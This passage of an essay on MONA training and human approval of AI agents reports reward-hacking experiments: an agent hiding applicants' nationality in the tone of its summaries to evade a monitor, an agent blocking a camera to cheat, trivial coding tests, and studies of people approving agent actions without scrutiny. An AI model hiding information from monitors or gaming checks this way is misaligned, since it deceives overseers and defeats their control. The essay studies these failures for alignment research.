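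The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

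The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a grid of 16 squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the session when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But the agent could push one box in front of the camera, blocking its view, and then deliver both. If the honest solution takes six moves and cheating takes 15, the agent earns 0.94 for the honest solution and 1.85 for cheating.

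The MONA paper shows most of its results as graphs, but Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact figures from the data DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The DeepMind team also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheat.

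### Where the good plans came from

These results are good evidence that approval of single steps can prevent some schemes that the overseer wouldn't notice. They are much weaker evidence on whether a proposer that knows nothing about people would suggest anything useful. Gemini had already learned from human text, so it could produce plausible tests and summaries from the start, like the imitators that can draft Hugh's emails.

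In the coding experiment, MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the accuracy score didn't reward varied ones either. The variety in the agent's tests most likely came from what Gemini already knew about writing them. The loan experiment gave similar evidence when, in one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it, probably because Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

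The agent on the grid had no human data to draw on. When the researchers removed the approval ratings, it could complete the task only by planning more steps ahead. This supports the claim that something has to guide the search.

But the approval came from a program that could already do the whole job. The researchers first calculated a perfect way to deliver one box, then rated each of the agent's moves by how well that solution would do from there. The redundancy argument applies fully here, because the overseer needed the agent only to test the method. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the ratings, the agent could still perform well without cheating if they let it plan a few steps ahead.

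### Six ways to arrive at a rating

An overseer who can't do the whole job needs another way to judge a step. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Here they are with Hugh as the overseer and Arthur as the agent:

| How Hugh arrives at his rating | What this means for Arthur |
|---|---|
| He predicts how well he could finish the task himself after this step | Arthur earns approval only for plans that Hugh could complete |
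| He predicts how useful the step will be if Arthur carries on | Hugh has to see why the step helps, but doesn't have to be able to finish the job |
| He asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The market may correctly predict a high reward without telling Hugh that Arthur will get it by cheating |
| He finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Arthur can nudge Hugh into completing a cheat without realising it |
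| He lets Arthur finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Any cheat that works in the simulator earns approval |
| He lets Arthur finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Arthur has the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The redundancy argument applies most strongly to the first method. That method is among the safest, but Arthur can't earn approval for the first step of a plan that Hugh couldn't carry out. The second method gives Arthur more freedom, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have come up with or carried out themselves. The MONA agents in the main comparisons learned from ratings of this second kind.

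Even the first method can improve on Hugh. Suppose he always opens a game with a move that gives him a 50% chance of winning, but he would win 60% of the time if he opened with a different move. A perfect imitator of Hugh wins half its games. An agent that always picks the move from which Hugh would be most likely to win wins at least 60%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with accurate ratings of this kind, MONA always does at least as well as imitating the expert.

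If Hugh had thought of a better move and rated it accurately, he would have played it himself. The agent helps by suggesting moves that wouldn't occur to him, or by applying his judgment where he has no time to. Approval would still be unlikely to produce a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. The MONA researchers accept this limitation, but they don't recommend the method for current systems, because today's reward hacking does limited harm and developers can usually detect it.

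As Hugh relies more on results, Arthur can use strategies that Hugh doesn't understand, including dishonest ones. The researchers tested this with the loan applications by having a frozen copy of the model decide each loan from the agent's summary, and using the outcome of that decision as the approval rating. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. The cheating returned once the rating depended on results, even though the agent was still trained on one step at a time.

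The dilemma in the redundancy argument therefore looks more like a sliding scale. At one end Arthur is safe but adds little beyond speed, and at the other he can surpass Hugh but has all the usual incentives to cheat. The second method is a promising compromise, though the experiments don't show how much useful work it would allow on a task Hugh couldn't do himself.

### When the approval is learned

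In these experiments, either another AI or a calculation supplied the approval. Christiano's design needs a learned model of a person's approval, and nobody has tested such a model with MONA at full scale. Heath took a small step towards it in Camera Dropbox by training two predictors on recorded moves. One estimated the chance that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of the cheat. The approval rating was the first estimate minus the second.

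The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval came from the perfect solution. Training lasted no more than 3,072 steps instead of about a million, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With more training, the best agent might have learned the task, the cheat or neither, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

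Heath's predictors learned from moves on a grid, where it is clear which behaviour is the cheat. A system that learns from people's approvals would also learn from those they gave without thinking.

### Do people read what they approve?

Coding agents now ask people for approval on a very large scale. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%.

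Anthropic ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

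That check is a learned classifier that blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it would have allowed. This is strong evidence that a program can spot obvious dangers better than a tired person can. It doesn't show that the program can identify what each user wants, because a harmless command can still do the wrong job.

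People seem to think more about what they want when they see a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. By the earlier formula, an answer about a plan carries at most 0.96 bits of information on average, and an answer to a permission request at most 0.19.

An AI that learned to predict "yes" to every permission prompt would be right 97% of the time but would miss every request that people refused. In interviews and surveys of this kind, people's reasons matter as much as their answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. An AI trained on such answers would learn to predict what Hugh approves when he is busy rather than what he would approve on reflection.

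Many approval prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it can run any code inside the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

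Agents that operate a web browser raise the same difficulty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched Operator work on websites with manipulative designs, and letting the playback continue counted as approval, so a person who stopped paying attention would have approved everything.

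Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still supervise it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This selective attention only helps if users can see problems while the agent is working.

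### Requiring the human to understand

Schulman's 2023 proposal in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* would require a human to understand a consequential action, and perhaps pass a quiz on it, before approving it, which would rule out uninformed approvals. He wanted the AI itself to enforce this requirement. He expected strong economic pressure to let AIs run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, because they could decide faster than people.

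Nobody seems to have tested the quiz, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether better explanations lead to better decisions. Some of its unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation, like Arthur's request to make public the folder that held Hugh's customer list. The study divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt, and each person judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones:

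| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

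Unsafe approvals fell as comprehension rose, which is encouraging for Schulman's idea. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two groups had the same facts, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and people may be less alert to real dangers, which are much rarer.

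Effort doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more of the defects on some than on others. Schulman's quiz might catch this kind of mistake if its questions covered what the person had failed to check, but the AI would have to identify those gaps.

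Understanding also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 300 prompts would take nearly three hours, so Schulman's rule is practical only for a small number of important decisions. He expected pressure to drop the rule because it would slow things down. He thought it a more serious flaw that regulators might use the rule to stop AIs from doing useful work, and compared this with New York's subway, where he said union lobbying had kept conductors on the trains.

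Teaching the human could make approval less restrictive, though. Experts recognized after the game that AlphaGo's 37th move was brilliant. If an AI could explain a plan like that beforehand, Hugh might approve it when he would otherwise have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely. A quiz can show that Hugh understood the explanation, but he could answer every question correctly and still believe something false.
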